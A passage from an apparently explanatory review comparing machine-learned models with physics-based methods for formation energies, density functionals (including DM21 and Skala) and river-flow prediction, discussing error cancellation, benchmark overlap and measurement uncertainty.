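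An earlier version of the method shows how much of the accuracy came from DFT. In *Enhancing materials property prediction by leveraging computational and experimental data*, Jha, Choudhary and colleagues (2019) used only the chemical formula as input and had about 1,770 measurements for training. When they cut these to a tenth, the error of a network trained on measurements alone rose from 0.124 to 0.474 eV/atom, while the error of a network pretrained on DFT calculations from OQMD rose from 0.064 to 0.108 eV/atom. The pretrained network was therefore more accurate with fewer than 200 measurements than the other network was with the full set.

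### How large was the margin over DFT?

In the 2022 abstract, the team compares the network's error of 0.064 eV/atom with a DFT error of "more than 0.076" and says that AI had significantly outperformed DFT for the first time. The two errors were calculated on different sets of compounds, although the paper's discussion describes the sets as the same. The 0.076 figure is the smallest of three DFT errors that the team calculated from all the compounds with both a measurement and a DFT result, including those used for training. DFT did better on the held-out compounds.

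| Database | DFT error, all shared compounds | DFT error, held-out compounds | Network error, same held-out compounds | Number held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 108 |
| Materials Project | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 126 |
| OQMD | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 125 |

On matched compounds, the network's error was 17% lower than OQMD's and 4% lower than the Materials Project's. Its error differed from JARVIS's by 0.001 eV/atom, far too little on 108 compounds to show that the network was more accurate. JARVIS is also the purest test of theory of the three because, according to Jha's 2019 paper, it applies no empirical corrections to its formation energies. OQMD does apply them, and the measurements used for its corrections may include some of the held-out compounds. This would have given OQMD a small unfair advantage, but it still had the largest error.

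Temperature also complicates the comparison. A standard DFT calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists usually measure formation energies at room temperature. Reents and colleagues put the resulting error at a few tens of meV/atom (thousandths of an eV per atom), which is larger than the network's margin over OQMD. The error is largest for elements that change structure between the two temperatures. Tin, for example, is a grey semiconductor in the cold and a white metal at room temperature, so the calculation and the experiment start from different forms of tin. A network fine-tuned on room-temperature data can learn the average effect of this mismatch. Part of its advantage may therefore come from being fitted to the quantity used in the test, while DFT calculates a slightly different one.

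The network is much faster than DFT, which Jha and colleagues say takes around ten hours per calculation even on a supercomputer. However, the network needs a crystal structure as input, and they took theirs from OQMD and the Materials Project. For a compound that nobody has made, someone would first have to work out a structure, usually with DFT. Jha and colleagues describe the network as a complement to DFT, useful for quickly screening many candidates before running calculations on the best ones. Their results support this claim much better than the headline claim that the network is more accurate than DFT.

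### Learning only the error

If DFT is already roughly right, a learned model can predict just the difference between the measured formation energy and the DFT value, and researchers can add that difference to the calculation. This hybrid model keeps the physical equations and uses data to correct the result.

*Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on 1,143 compounds. The measured formation energies had a standard deviation of 0.80 eV/atom, but their differences from DFT had a standard deviation of only 0.17 eV/atom, so even a mediocre prediction of the difference leaves a small error. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On 229 held-out compounds, it reduced the error from 0.0955 eV/atom for Materials Project values to 0.0617. It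 was also more accurate than several neural networks, including pretrained ones. The result is close to what Jha and colleagues achieved with a much more complex model, though the test compounds were different.

Gong and colleagues also compared their model with r²SCAN, a better functional that takes more computation than PBE. On the 122 held-out compounds with r²SCAN results, the error was 0.0825 eV/atom for r²SCAN, 0.0935 for corrected PBE and 0.0542 for PBE with the random forest on top. The learned correction thus made PBE more accurate than uncorrected r²SCAN.

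Reents and colleagues started from PBEsol calculations for 1,384 crystals with measured formation energies and improved the calculations in two steps, using a better functional and a learned correction.

1. They kept the PBEsol crystal structures but recomputed the energies with PET-OMATPES, a neural network that other researchers had trained to imitate r²SCAN calculations. This took no new DFT calculations and no measured formation energies.
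2. They trained a second, smaller model to predict the remaining difference from experiment. Its inputs were numbers that PET-OMATPES computes internally for each crystal. They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the data, each time holding out a fifth of the crystals.

| Method | Error against experiment (eV/atom) |
|---|---|
| PBEsol | 0.178 |
| Network imitating r²SCAN | 0.085 |
| PBEsol plus learned correction | 0.052 |
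| Network imitating r²SCAN plus learned correction | 0.049 |

The first step reduced the error by 0.093 eV/atom, more than half its original value. The improvement came from the physics of r²SCAN, which the network that produced the new energies only reproduced. PBEsol and PBE formation energies were about 0.13 eV/atom too high on average, and this bias disappeared for the PBEsol structures.

The second step reduced the error to 0.049. But the learned correction could reach almost the same accuracy directly from PBEsol (third row of the table). For compounds like those in the data, the measurements can therefore make up for nearly all of the difference between the two functionals. The better functional should matter more for compounds unlike any that chemists have measured, because its advantage does not depend on having similar examples.

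All of the best results here relied on DFT. Jha's network needed hundreds of thousands of DFT results for pretraining, and the corrections of Gong and of Reents start from a DFT energy or an approximation of one. Models trained on measurements alone did worse. Without pretraining, Jha's 2019 and 2022 networks had about two and five times the error, respectively. In every comparison by Gong and colleagues, a model trained on the difference between DFT and measured energies beat the same model trained directly on the measurements.

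### How accurate are the measurements?

When a model's error is around 0.05 eV/atom, the uncertainty of the measurements matters too. *Experimental formation enthalpies for intermetallic phases and other inorganic compounds* (Kim et al., 2017) reports a mean uncertainty of 0.0225 eV/atom for measurements by calorimetry, but different sources can disagree by much more. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two experimental databases, in which the values for 75 compounds differed by 0.082 eV/atom on average. Their own comparison of two databases gave 0.054 eV/atom for 67 compounds. Reents and colleagues therefore give the experimental uncertainty as a range, from about 0.025 to more than 0.07 eV/atom.

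Even a perfect theory would appear to have an error as large as the average error of the measurements. If the errors of a model and of the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve, their average sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Under that assumption, the best result of Reents and colleagues, 0.049 eV/atom, implies a true model error of about 0.042 if the measurements are typically off by 0.025, but only about 0.02 if they are typically off by 0.045. Nobody can say which is closer without better measurements, so a further fall in the model's apparent error would be hard to interpret.

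Random noise in the measurements raises the error of both the theory and the learned model, so it favours neither. But a learned model can reproduce a bias that many of the measurements share, like that of the slow stopwatch described earlier, and score better for it. An uncorrected DFT calculation cannot benefit from such a bias. All the learned models above were trained and tested on measurements from the same collections, so some of their advantage could come from this effect. Testing them on new measurements from other laboratories would show how much.

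How researchers clean the data can also affect the result. Reents and colleagues removed compounds for which two sources differed by more than 0.15 eV/atom, and compounds for which the measurement differed from the OQMD value by more than 0.5 eV/atom. The second rule is reasonable because so large a gap may well be a measurement error, but it also removes any compound for which DFT really was that wrong. It made little difference here, removing only 13 of about 2,400 compounds.

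### A smaller error can give the wrong crystal

A compound is stable only if it has a negative formation energy and a lower energy than any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. Materials scientists check this by plotting formation energy against composition and drawing the lowest envelope under all the points, called the convex hull. Compounds on the hull are stable. Those above it can release energy by breaking up into others, though some slightly above it still exist in practice.

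The energy differences that determine whether a compound is stable are much smaller than formation energies. Among 85,014 compounds in the Materials Project, Bartel and colleagues found an average formation energy of −1.42 eV/atom, while the average energy relative to competing compounds was 0.06 eV/atom. A method can therefore predict formation energies with small errors and still misjudge which compounds are stable. In a hypothetical system with three compounds, A₃B, AB and AB₃, an equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃, counted by atoms, has the same composition as AB, so AB is stable if its energy per atom is below the average of theirs.

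| | A₃B | AB | AB₃ | AB relative to the mixture | Verdict on AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values (eV/atom) | −1.00 | −1.03 | −1.00 | −0.03 | stable |
| Theory, always 0.20 too high | −0.80 | −0.83 | −0.80 | −0.03 | stable |
| Learned model, off by 0.05 either way | −1.05 | −0.98 | −1.05 | +0.07 | unstable |

The theory's error is four times as large as the learned model's, but it cancels in the subtraction. Real DFT errors often cancel in the same way. A comparison between oxides has the same number of oxygen atoms on both sides, so an error in the reference energy of oxygen cancels exactly. That error contributed most to GGAs losing the test on formation energies, but it is largely harmless when predicting which of several oxides is stable. Bartel and colleagues put the DFT error for stability as low as 0.04 eV/atom for a substantial fraction of reactions, well under its error for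 formation energies.

They then tested six learned models that predict formation energy from the chemical formula. These models' errors cancelled much less. Five of the six classified compounds correctly as stable or unstable 58–65% of the time, and the sixth 76%. Calling every compound unstable would have been right 60% of the time. In a harder test, the team held out 267 lithium-manganese oxides containing another metal, of which nine were stable. No formula-based model found more than three of the nine. A model that also used the crystal structure found five, but wrongly called six others stable. These tests compared the models with DFT rather than experiment, so they measure how well the models reproduce DFT's classifications, including any wrong ones.

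Gong and colleagues checked their correction against experiment using 20 pairs of held-out compounds, each pair made of the same elements. They conclude that the corrected values predict the energy difference within a pair better than DFT does. The average error, calculated from the values they list, falls from 0.109 to 0.085 eV/atom. However, the correction improved the prediction for only ten pairs, and nearly all of the average gain came from two of them, one of tungsten borides and one of manganese antimonides. For two sodium oxides, the DFT difference was almost exactly right (0.543 eV/atom against a measured 0.544), and the correction changed it to 0.333.

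When Gong and colleagues applied their correction to the Materials Project database, about 800 compounds moved from clearly unstable to nearly or fully stable, and around 100 of these were already known to exist. One was MnSnIr, which DFT had placed 0.51 eV/atom above the hull. But about 1,000 compounds moved the other way, including LiNbGeO₅, which chemists have made and DFT had correctly placed on the hull. Most of the compounds that moved this way had four or five elements, while about 90% of the compounds with measurements had only two, a case of distribution shift. Gong and colleagues advise checking the model's predictions carefully for compounds with more than three elements.

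Reents and colleagues counted such reversals, which they call stability flips, and found a way to limit them. Their correction model has a setting that penalizes complicated fits, so that similar crystals receive similar corrections and more of the error cancels. With the weakest penalty and a strict definition of stability, more than 15% of the crystals flipped. Stronger penalties brought this below 10%, or even below 5%, but also lowered average accuracy somewhat. When the researchers shuffled the corrections at random among the crystals, up to 45% flipped.

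A flip may correct a mistake in the original verdict. Most of the flips relative to PBEsol appeared when Reents and colleagues switched to the network imitating r²SCAN, before they applied any correction fitted to measurements. The learned correction then changed the verdict for only about 3.5% of the crystals.

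## Density functionals fitted to data: better energies and worse electron densities

The corrections of Gong and of Reents adjusted the energies DFT produced and did not change the functional. Quantum chemists also fit the functional itself to data, which puts the learned part inside the theory. A functional determines both a molecule's energy and its electron density, but developers have fitted mostly to energies. In 2017 a team led from Moscow reported that many functionals developed since the early 2000s gave better energies but worse densities than earlier ones.

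Most of the reference values in this dispute were calculated rather than measured. For small molecules, methods such as coupled cluster approximate the full quantum-mechanical problem much more closely than DFT does but need far more computation, and chemists judge functionals against their results. The main measured values below are ionization energies. Chemists usually give errors in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and an error under about 1 kcal/mol (0.043 eV per molecule) counts as "chemical accuracy".

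### Exact conditions or fitted parameters

Nobody knows the exact exchange-correlation functional, but theorists have proved many facts about it. For instance, the energy of two molecules far apart must equal the sum of their separate energies. John Perdew, a physicist at Temple University, and his colleagues design functionals to satisfy such exact conditions. Their SCAN functional satisfies 17 of them, and they did not fit it to any molecule or solid, as Kirkpatrick, McMorrow and colleagues (2021) note in *Pushing the frontiers of density functionals by solving the fractional electron problem*.

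Donald Truhlar's group at the University of Minnesota starts instead from a flexible formula and fits its coefficients to large sets of reference energies. *The quest for a universal density functional* (2012), by Peverati and Truhlar, calls the exact functional "essentially unknowable". The best functional for one application is often not the best for another, so they compare functionals across a broad range of databases. MN15, one of the Minnesota functionals, has 59 adjustable coefficients. Many functionals of both schools are hybrids, which calculate part of the exchange energy from the wavefunctions of individual electrons, as the older Hartree–Fock method does. This makes them slower than GGAs and meta-GGAs.

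Functionals are often fitted to atomization energies, the energies needed to pull molecules apart into single atoms. Perdew, Sun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why Density Functionals Should Not Be Judged Primarily by Atomization Energies* that a functional's accuracy on these energies is a poor guide to its accuracy on typical reactions. Electron spins cancel in most molecules but not in most chemically active atoms, so errors in how a functional treats spin affect atomization energies much more than they affect typical reactions.

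### Energy and density as separate tests

*Simple and Efficient Route toward Improved Energetics* explains that a DFT calculation uses the functional twice, once to find the density and once to calculate the energy. The exact functional would get both right, but an approximate one can make an error at each step, and the two errors can cancel.

Suppose a single number x describes the density and the exact energy is E(x) = −10 + (x − 1)², which has its minimum of −10 at x = 1. The approximate functional −10 + (x − 1.1)² has the same minimum energy, but at x = 1.1, so its density is 10% too high. At the true density it gives −9.99, an error of +0.01 due to the functional itself. Using the wrong density lowers the energy by 0.01, which cancels this error.

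The density in this example is wrong by 0.1, but that changes the energy by only 0.1², or 0.01. *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (Chen, Truhlar and He, 2026) states that, in general, the energy error caused by a wrong density is proportional to the square of the density error. Fitting a functional to energies therefore constrains the density only weakly, which makes the density a largely independent check on the functional. The density also determines other properties, such as the dipole moment, which describes how unevenly a molecule's charge is distributed.

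### The 2017 test

Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017), in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, used 128 functionals to calculate the electron densities of 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons. These ranged from neutral neon to neon stripped of eight electrons. The team compared the density, its gradient (how steeply it changes) and its Laplacian (how sharply it curves) with reference values. In a later summary, Medvedev describes the reference densities as coupled-cluster calculations.

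Densities improved for decades as the theory advanced, then began to get worse. According to *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), an article from the team's institute, a large fraction of modern functionals gave worse densities than those of 1974. The worst of the modern ones were mostly flexible formulas with about 20 parameters that their developers had tuned to the energies and shapes of a few hundred molecules at most. The best all came from theoretical derivations. Medvedev wondered "how on Earth can they provide better energies from worse densities?" Cancelling errors would explain it. Sharon Hammes-Schiffer warns of "the right results for the wrong reasons" in the subtitle of her commentary, *A conundrum for density functional theory* (2017), which appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the team's paper.

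Perdew was one of the authors. The Moscow researchers had asked for his opinion on their early results, and he pointed out that their original test should not have included negative ions. So a leader of one school helped test the other, but the reference densities do not depend on either school's functionals.

### Objections to the test

Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, objected first to the choice of systems. Ten of the 14 have charges from +3 to +8. Making such ions takes tens of electronvolts, and their electrons are packed far more tightly than the outer electrons that form chemical bonds. Kepp also found that only nine functionals had caused the downturn, almost all from one research group in 2011–2012. Lehtola (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *interesting article in Science on DFT*, likewise thought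 the finding was really about the Minnesota functionals and small atoms.

The choice of error measure also affected the ranking. M06-2X, a Minnesota functional, ranked very low mainly because of errors in its Laplacian. The team had also taken its energy errors from benchmarks of ordinary molecules, so the energies and the densities belonged to different systems. Kepp calculated energies for the ions themselves and compared them with measured ionization energies. Removing two electrons from a B⁺ ion takes 63.085 eV. B3LYP, a popular hybrid from 1993, was off by 0.03 eV, and PBE0, the hybrid version of PBE, by nearly ten times as much. Over the whole series of ions, B3LYP and M06-2X were clearly more accurate than most of the other functionals. After a correction for relativity, coupled cluster agreed with every measurement to within 0.03 eV, which supports its use as the reference.

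M06-2X's accurate energies do not refute the claim that some functionals combine good energies with bad densities. Kepp's objection to the compact ions is stronger, because a functional could fail on them and still describe chemical bonds well. Brorsen, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Is the accuracy of density functional theory for atomization energies and densities*, tested the bonds of small molecules instead. They found that accuracy in the density no longer correlated with accuracy in the energy among hybrids developed since 2000. They did not find this loss of correlation among GGAs and meta-GGAs.

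Others doubted that the density errors had much practical effect. *Improving results by improving densities* argues that modern functionals give excellent densities in most practical calculations, so substituting the exact density would barely change the energy error. Baerends, in the collective discussion *DFT exchange*, adds that two similar densities need not have similar energies, since the theory does not specify how the energy depends on the density. Improving the density therefore does not guarantee better energies.

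### Adding densities to the fit

Chen and colleagues tested eight hybrids on a wider range of chemistry, using coupled-cluster densities for 145 atoms, molecules and ions. They measured error as the squared difference between two densities, integrated over all space.

| Hybrid functional | Main approach | Density error (thousandths of an atomic unit) |
|---|---|---|
| PBE0 | exact conditions | 1.35 |
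| SCAN0 | exact conditions | 1.40 |
| B3LYP | a few fitted parameters | 1.81 |
| ωB97M-V | fitted to energies | 1.35 |
| M06-2X | fitted to energies | 2.33 |
| CF22D | fitted to energies | 8.07 |
| MN15 | fitted to energies | 26.05 |
| DCH-D4 | fitted to energies, with a limit on density error | 1.19 |

MN15's error is 19 times that of PBE0, so the problem extends beyond highly charged ions. But fitting to energies does not always spoil the density. ωB97M-V does as well as PBE0, and M06-2X has less than twice PBE0's error.

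The team's new functional, DCH-D4, uses the same formula as MN15, which co-author Truhlar's group developed. The researchers fitted it to 1,500 reaction energies while limiting the density error on 98 molecules. On 19 sets of energies outside the fit, its error was 0.96 times that of the leading hybrids, compared with 1.76 times for MN15. The density limit cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because MN15 was fitted to different energies. A tighter limit improved densities and dipole moments further but raised the error on the training energies by 9%.

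A second experiment isolates the effect of the fitting target. Chen and colleagues added a small neural network to PBE and another to SCAN. They trained each network once on six energies alone, and once on the same energies plus the densities of 11 atoms, ions and two-atom molecules. They tested the resulting functionals on the atomization energies of 103 molecules and the densities of 98.

| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Density error (thousandths of an atomic unit) |
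|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE + network trained on energies | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE + network trained on energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN + network trained on energies | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN + network trained on energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

The second row reproduces the 2017 pattern in a controlled setting. Training PBE on energies alone improved its energies but worsened its densities. Adding densities to the training improved both. SCAN was already much better than PBE, and training it on six energies made both its energies and its densities worse. A training set this small can easily lead to overfitting, and the effect may be weaker with thousands of energies. But it does not always disappear with more data, since the table of hybrids shows it for MN15, whose developers had a large database.

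### DM21 and fractional electrons

DeepMind's 2021 functional DM21 combines the two approaches by turning exact conditions into training data. These conditions concern fictitious atoms with a fractional number of electrons, whose exact energy lies on a straight line between the energies for the neighbouring whole numbers. A bare proton has an energy of 0 and a hydrogen atom −13.6 eV, so a proton with half an electron must have an energy of −6.8 eV.

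If the ion H₂⁺ separates while its one electron stays equally shared, each proton ends up with half an electron. The total energy is 2 × (−6.8), or −13.6 eV, the same as for one atom and one bare proton. Most functionals give a curve that sags below the straight line. If a functional gave −8.0 eV for half an electron, the separated ion would have an energy of −16.0 eV, making it seem 2.4 eV too stable. For the same reason, such functionals tend to spread charge over neighbouring molecules when it belongs on one of them. A similar condition covers atoms with fractional spin. There, the usual functionals give energies that are too high when neutral molecules break apart.

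Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained DM21, a neural-network functional with about 400,000 parameters, on 1,161 reaction energies from published or new high-accuracy calculations and 1,074 examples of atoms with fractional charge or spin. On a benchmark of two-atom molecules being pulled apart, DM21's average error was 13.2 kcal/mol, while SCAN and three popular hybrids had errors of 53 to 70. DM21 was also the most accurate of the five on GMTKN55, a standard benchmark of 1,505 energies in 55 sets, with an error of 1.50 kcal/mol against 1.98 for the next best. On one of these sets, made of randomly arranged atoms unlike anything in the training data, DM21's error was under 5 kcal/mol and SCAN's was 15.

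In *Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals by solving the fractional electron problem"*, Gerasimov, Losev, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2022) questioned whether DM21 had generalized from its fractional examples. A fully separated H₂⁺ is equivalent to two protons with half an electron each, which was in the training data. They put the overlap between the bond-breaking benchmark and the training data at about 50%. They also noted that a version of DM21 trained without the fractional examples was slightly more accurate on GMTKN55 as a whole, so the case for those examples depended heavily on the bond-breaking test.

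Gerasimov and colleagues also disputed the DM21 result for a compressed chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, which its developers had reported as correctly showing no magnetic pattern. The critics could not get the DM21 calculation to converge, but with the version trained without fractional examples they found a magnetic solution 44.4 kcal/mol lower in energy than the non-magnetic one. They suspected that the original calculation had stopped at the wrong solution too. In *Response to Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (2022), the DM21 team rejected the overlap estimate and called the critics' points incorrect or irrelevant to its main conclusions.

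The fractional condition is meant to carry over from atoms to molecules, so the overlap is not ordinary leakage. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had also shown that DM21 behaved roughly correctly for fragments such as CH₃, though all the fractional training examples were single atoms. But the far end of each bond-breaking curve mainly tests whether the network had learned those examples. The middle of the curve, where the atoms are neither bonded nor fully separate, is harder, and DM21 sometimes gave neutral molecules a false hump in the energy there. Its developers could remove the hump by allowing fractional numbers of electrons in the orbitals.

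### Skala

Microsoft's functional Skala relies much more on data. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, and the 2026 version, Skala-1.1, has 385,217 parameters and about 400,000 energy differences in its training set. High-accuracy calculations supplied most of these, with an expected error of at most 1 kcal/mol against experiment. Leaving aside a separate standard correction for weak long-range attraction, the functional has the form

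E_xc = −(3/4)(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (n↑^(4/3) + n↓^(4/3)) f dr,

where n↑ and n↓ are the densities of electrons with each spin. With f = 1, this is the exchange energy in the local density approximation. The network calculates f at every point from the same information a meta-GGA uses, plus information from other points around the same atom.

Skala's form enforces some exact conditions. The network can only produce values of f within fixed limits, so the energy cannot fall below a proven lower bound. The form also gives the right behaviour when a density is squeezed uniformly, and makes the total energy of distant molecules equal the sum of their separate energies. One further condition emerged from the data. The kinetic part of the correlation energy must be positive, because electrons move faster when they avoid one another. Skala mostly violated this condition when trained only on atomization energies,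 but satisfied it for the atoms tested when trained on the full set.

The table gives errors on GMTKN55 as a weighted average that adjusts for the different sizes of the energies in the 55 sets. The dipole scores are for 151 structures with accurate reference values.

| Functional | Type | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Dipole error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | meta-GGA | 7.25 | 8.95 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 6.38 | 7.09 |
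| M06-2X | hybrid | 4.83 | 7.73 |
| ωB97X-V | hybrid | 3.96 | 5.18 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 3.23 | 5.84 |
| Skala-1.1 | learned | 2.80 | 4.43 |

Skala was the most accurate of eight functionals on 32 of the 55 sets. On a separate collection of atomization energies, its average error was 1.23 kcal/mol, or 0.92 without the molecules that are hardest for standard methods. Evaluating the exchange-correlation part takes three to six times as long with a hybrid as with Skala. DM21's error by the same weighted average is 3.97, no better than ωB97X-V's, so its lead in 2021 depended partly on which score was used.

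M06-2X gives more accurate energies than B3LYP but less accurate dipole moments, and ωB97M-V differs from ωB97X-V in the same way. Skala is best on both. Luise and colleagues first trained it on densities from B3LYP and then on densities that Skala itself produced. In this second stage, errors in energies and dipole moments fell together, which is evidence against the kind of error cancellation that Medvedev and colleagues described. Comparing whole densities would be a stronger test, because very different densities can have the same dipole moment. The team also used these 151 structures to monitor training, so the structures are not a fully independent test.

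Luise and colleagues cite newer hybrids with neural-network parts that are more accurate than Skala on GMTKN55, with errors as low as 2.47 kcal/mol, but these take more computing time and their developers trained them on parts of the benchmark. By August 2026, Skala was available in the simulation program CP2K and developers were adding it to four others, according to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*.

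Skala's gains are uneven. Luise and colleagues report an error of 1.25 kcal/mol for the binding energies of water clusters, compared with 0.77 for B97M-V, a conventional meta-GGA. On the GMTKN55 subset that includes the dissociation of H₂⁺, Skala's error is 12.68 kcal/mol, compared with 8.67 for M06-2X. The fractional-charge condition addresses this kind of problem, but Luise and colleagues do not list it among the conditions they built into Skala.

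Benchmarks like GMTKN55 contain energy differences, so they do not directly test the exchange-correlation energy. *XC100* (Khanna and Zimmerman, 2026) provides reference values for this energy in 100 atoms and molecules, derived from highly accurate wavefunction calculations. Developers can use these values to test or train functionals. The paper also describes an earlier neural GGA trained on the densities, exchange-correlation energies and related potentials of only five atoms and two molecules. This functional gave much better total energies and densities than PBE, and was about as accurate as SCAN on 19 of the GMTKN55 sets.

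## River flow: one network against calibrated models of each basin

Unlike chemists, who know the equations that govern a molecule and struggle mainly to solve them, hydrologists have no comparable equations for a river basin, the area of land that drains to one point on a river. The laws at this scale were still on a 2019 list of unsolved problems in hydrology, as Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) note in *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?* Hydrologists therefore usually adjust a simplified model to each river separately. In 2019, one neural network trained on records from hundreds of US basins predicted the flow of rivers that were not in its training data. It was more accurate than a conventional model that researchers had adjusted to those same rivers.

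### Stores of water and calibrated parameters

The conventional models turn daily weather into daily river flow. The simpler ones, called conceptual models, treat a basin as a few connected stores, typically for snow, soil water and groundwater. They conserve water, a rule that Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, write as

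dS/dt = I(t) − O(t),

where S is the water stored, I the water coming in and O the water going out.

Suppose a basin has a single store that holds 100 mm of water, averaged over its area, and releases 5% of its contents to the river each day. If 20 mm of rain falls and 2 mm evaporates, the store rises to 118 mm, releases 5.9 mm and ends the day at 112.1 mm. Evaporation (2 mm), flow to the river (5.9 mm) and the increase in storage (12.1 mm) account for all 20 mm of rain. Without further rain or evaporation, the flow halves about every two weeks.

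Nobody can measure the 5% directly, because it summarizes the soils, slopes and rocks of the whole basin. Hydrologists calibrate such parameters by trying many combinations and keeping the one that best reproduces past flow. For the Sacramento Soil Moisture Accounting model (SAC-SMA), a standard conceptual model, Frame and colleagues ran 10,000 trials in every basin. Ahmadalipour points out that different combinations can give similar flows.

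Calibration needs a long gauge record from the river, and most rivers don't have one. Borrowing parameters from other basins works badly. *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) notes that traditional models become much less accurate when hydrologists calibrate them for many basins together.

### A network with a memory

Today's flow can depend on snow that fell months ago, so a learned model also needs some form of storage. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the weather day by day and updates a set of numbers called the cell state. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) gives the update, in slightly different notation, as

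sₜ = fₜ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ.

Here sₜ is the state on day t and gₜ is new information computed from that day's inputs. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the new information enters, and the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old state remains. Both gates take values between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates every day. An output gate controls how strongly the state affects the predicted flow.

One of these numbers might come to represent snow. If it is 0.50 on a day of snowfall, with f = 0.99, i = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the new state is 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.74. On a warm spring day, f might drop to 0.6 and the new information to zero, which would reduce the state to 0.44. This resembles melting, but an ordinary LSTM can create or lose water, because no rule requires the missing 0.30 to appear in the river.

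The LSTMs that Frame and colleagues trained had 128 such numbers and used a year of weather data for each prediction. Their inputs also included fixed facts about each basin's soils, climate, vegetation, topography and geology, so a single network could predict different responses to the same storm in different basins.

### Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists usually score a flow prediction by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

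NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)².

Suppose the observed flows on five days are 2, 4, 12, 6 and 1 m³/s, with a mean of 5, and a model predicts 3, 4, 9, 7 and 2. The squared errors sum to 12 and the squared differences from the mean sum to 76, so the NSE is 1 − 12/76, or 0.84. A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the mean every day scores 0, a baseline that is easy to beat on a river with strong seasons.

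Squaring the errors gives floods a large weight. In the example, the peak day contributes 9 of the 12 units of error. Underpredicting the flow every day lowers the score surprisingly little. A model that predicted exactly 15% too little on each of the five days would score 0.94.

### Predicting rivers without their records

*Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) uses about 30 years of daily data from 531 US basins in CAMELS, a public collection of records from rivers with largely natural flow. The basins range from 4 to 2,000 km² and from very wet to very dry. The researchers divided them into groups and predicted the flow in each group with LSTMs trained only on the other groups. To compare, they calibrated SAC-SMA separately for every basin on 15 years of its own flow. They also included the US National Water Model, a physics-based model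 that calculates how water moves across the whole country on a grid.

| Model | Flow records from the test basin | Median NSE over 531 basins |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 0.69 |
| SAC-SMA | 15 years, used for calibration | 0.64 |
| National Water Model | not calibrated basin by basin | 0.58 |

The LSTM beat SAC-SMA by a moderate margin despite the severe handicap of not having trained on the test basins. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, a 2025 comparison of network designs, cites a later test with a wider margin, in which the LSTMs had also trained on earlier flow from the test basins. The averaged predictions of ten LSTMs reached a median NSE of 0.821 on the same number of basins, against 0.705 for SAC-SMA. Those LSTMs used three weather datasets at once, which made them more accurate than they were with any single one.

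Careless calibration can make a rival model perform worse than it should, so Kratzert's team used existing runs of five kinds of traditional model for the comparison in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors*. Other research groups had calibrated most of these models.

### From test basins to flood warnings

Google has since applied the method to floods worldwide. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), the preprint of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Nearing and a Google-led team, compares the company's forecasts with those of the European Union's Copernicus Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). For extreme floods in basins without gauges, the learned forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, GloFAS's forecasts for the current day. By then, Google's public warning system was using the model in over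 80 countries.

Where GloFAS has local records to calibrate on, its disadvantage may disappear. *AIFL* (2026) describes another global LSTM, tested at 2,003 gauges on data from January 2021 to September 2024. It was scored with a version of the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines the correlation between predicted and observed flow with the errors in the predicted average and variability, and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. The LSTM's median was 0.66, compared with a reported 0.70 for GloFAS at its 1,995 calibrated stations. The two scores come from different stations and different kinds of weather data. GloFAS was run with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, whereas the LSTM was tested under operational conditions. The figures therefore cannot be used to rank the two systems, but they give no sign that the LSTM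 is well ahead at gauged sites.

A network can also score well over all days but detect floods poorly. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) reports a median KGE of 0.60 at 892 stations, each predicted by a network that had not trained on it. For floods with return periods of 1.5 to 500 years, the average F1 score was only 0.185, although the paper describes the floods as well detected. F1 combines the share of floods detected with the share of alarms that were correct. A system would score 0.2 if it detected one flood in five and one in five of its alarms was correct.

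The regions that most need forecasts for ungauged rivers also have the least training data. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026), a study in southern Africa, finds that data shortages are still the largest obstacle to deep learning in African basins. It adds that studies of this kind often overlook human influence on rivers. The CAMELS basins are largely natural, so results from them do little to show how well a model handles that influence.

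### Did the data already contain a theory?

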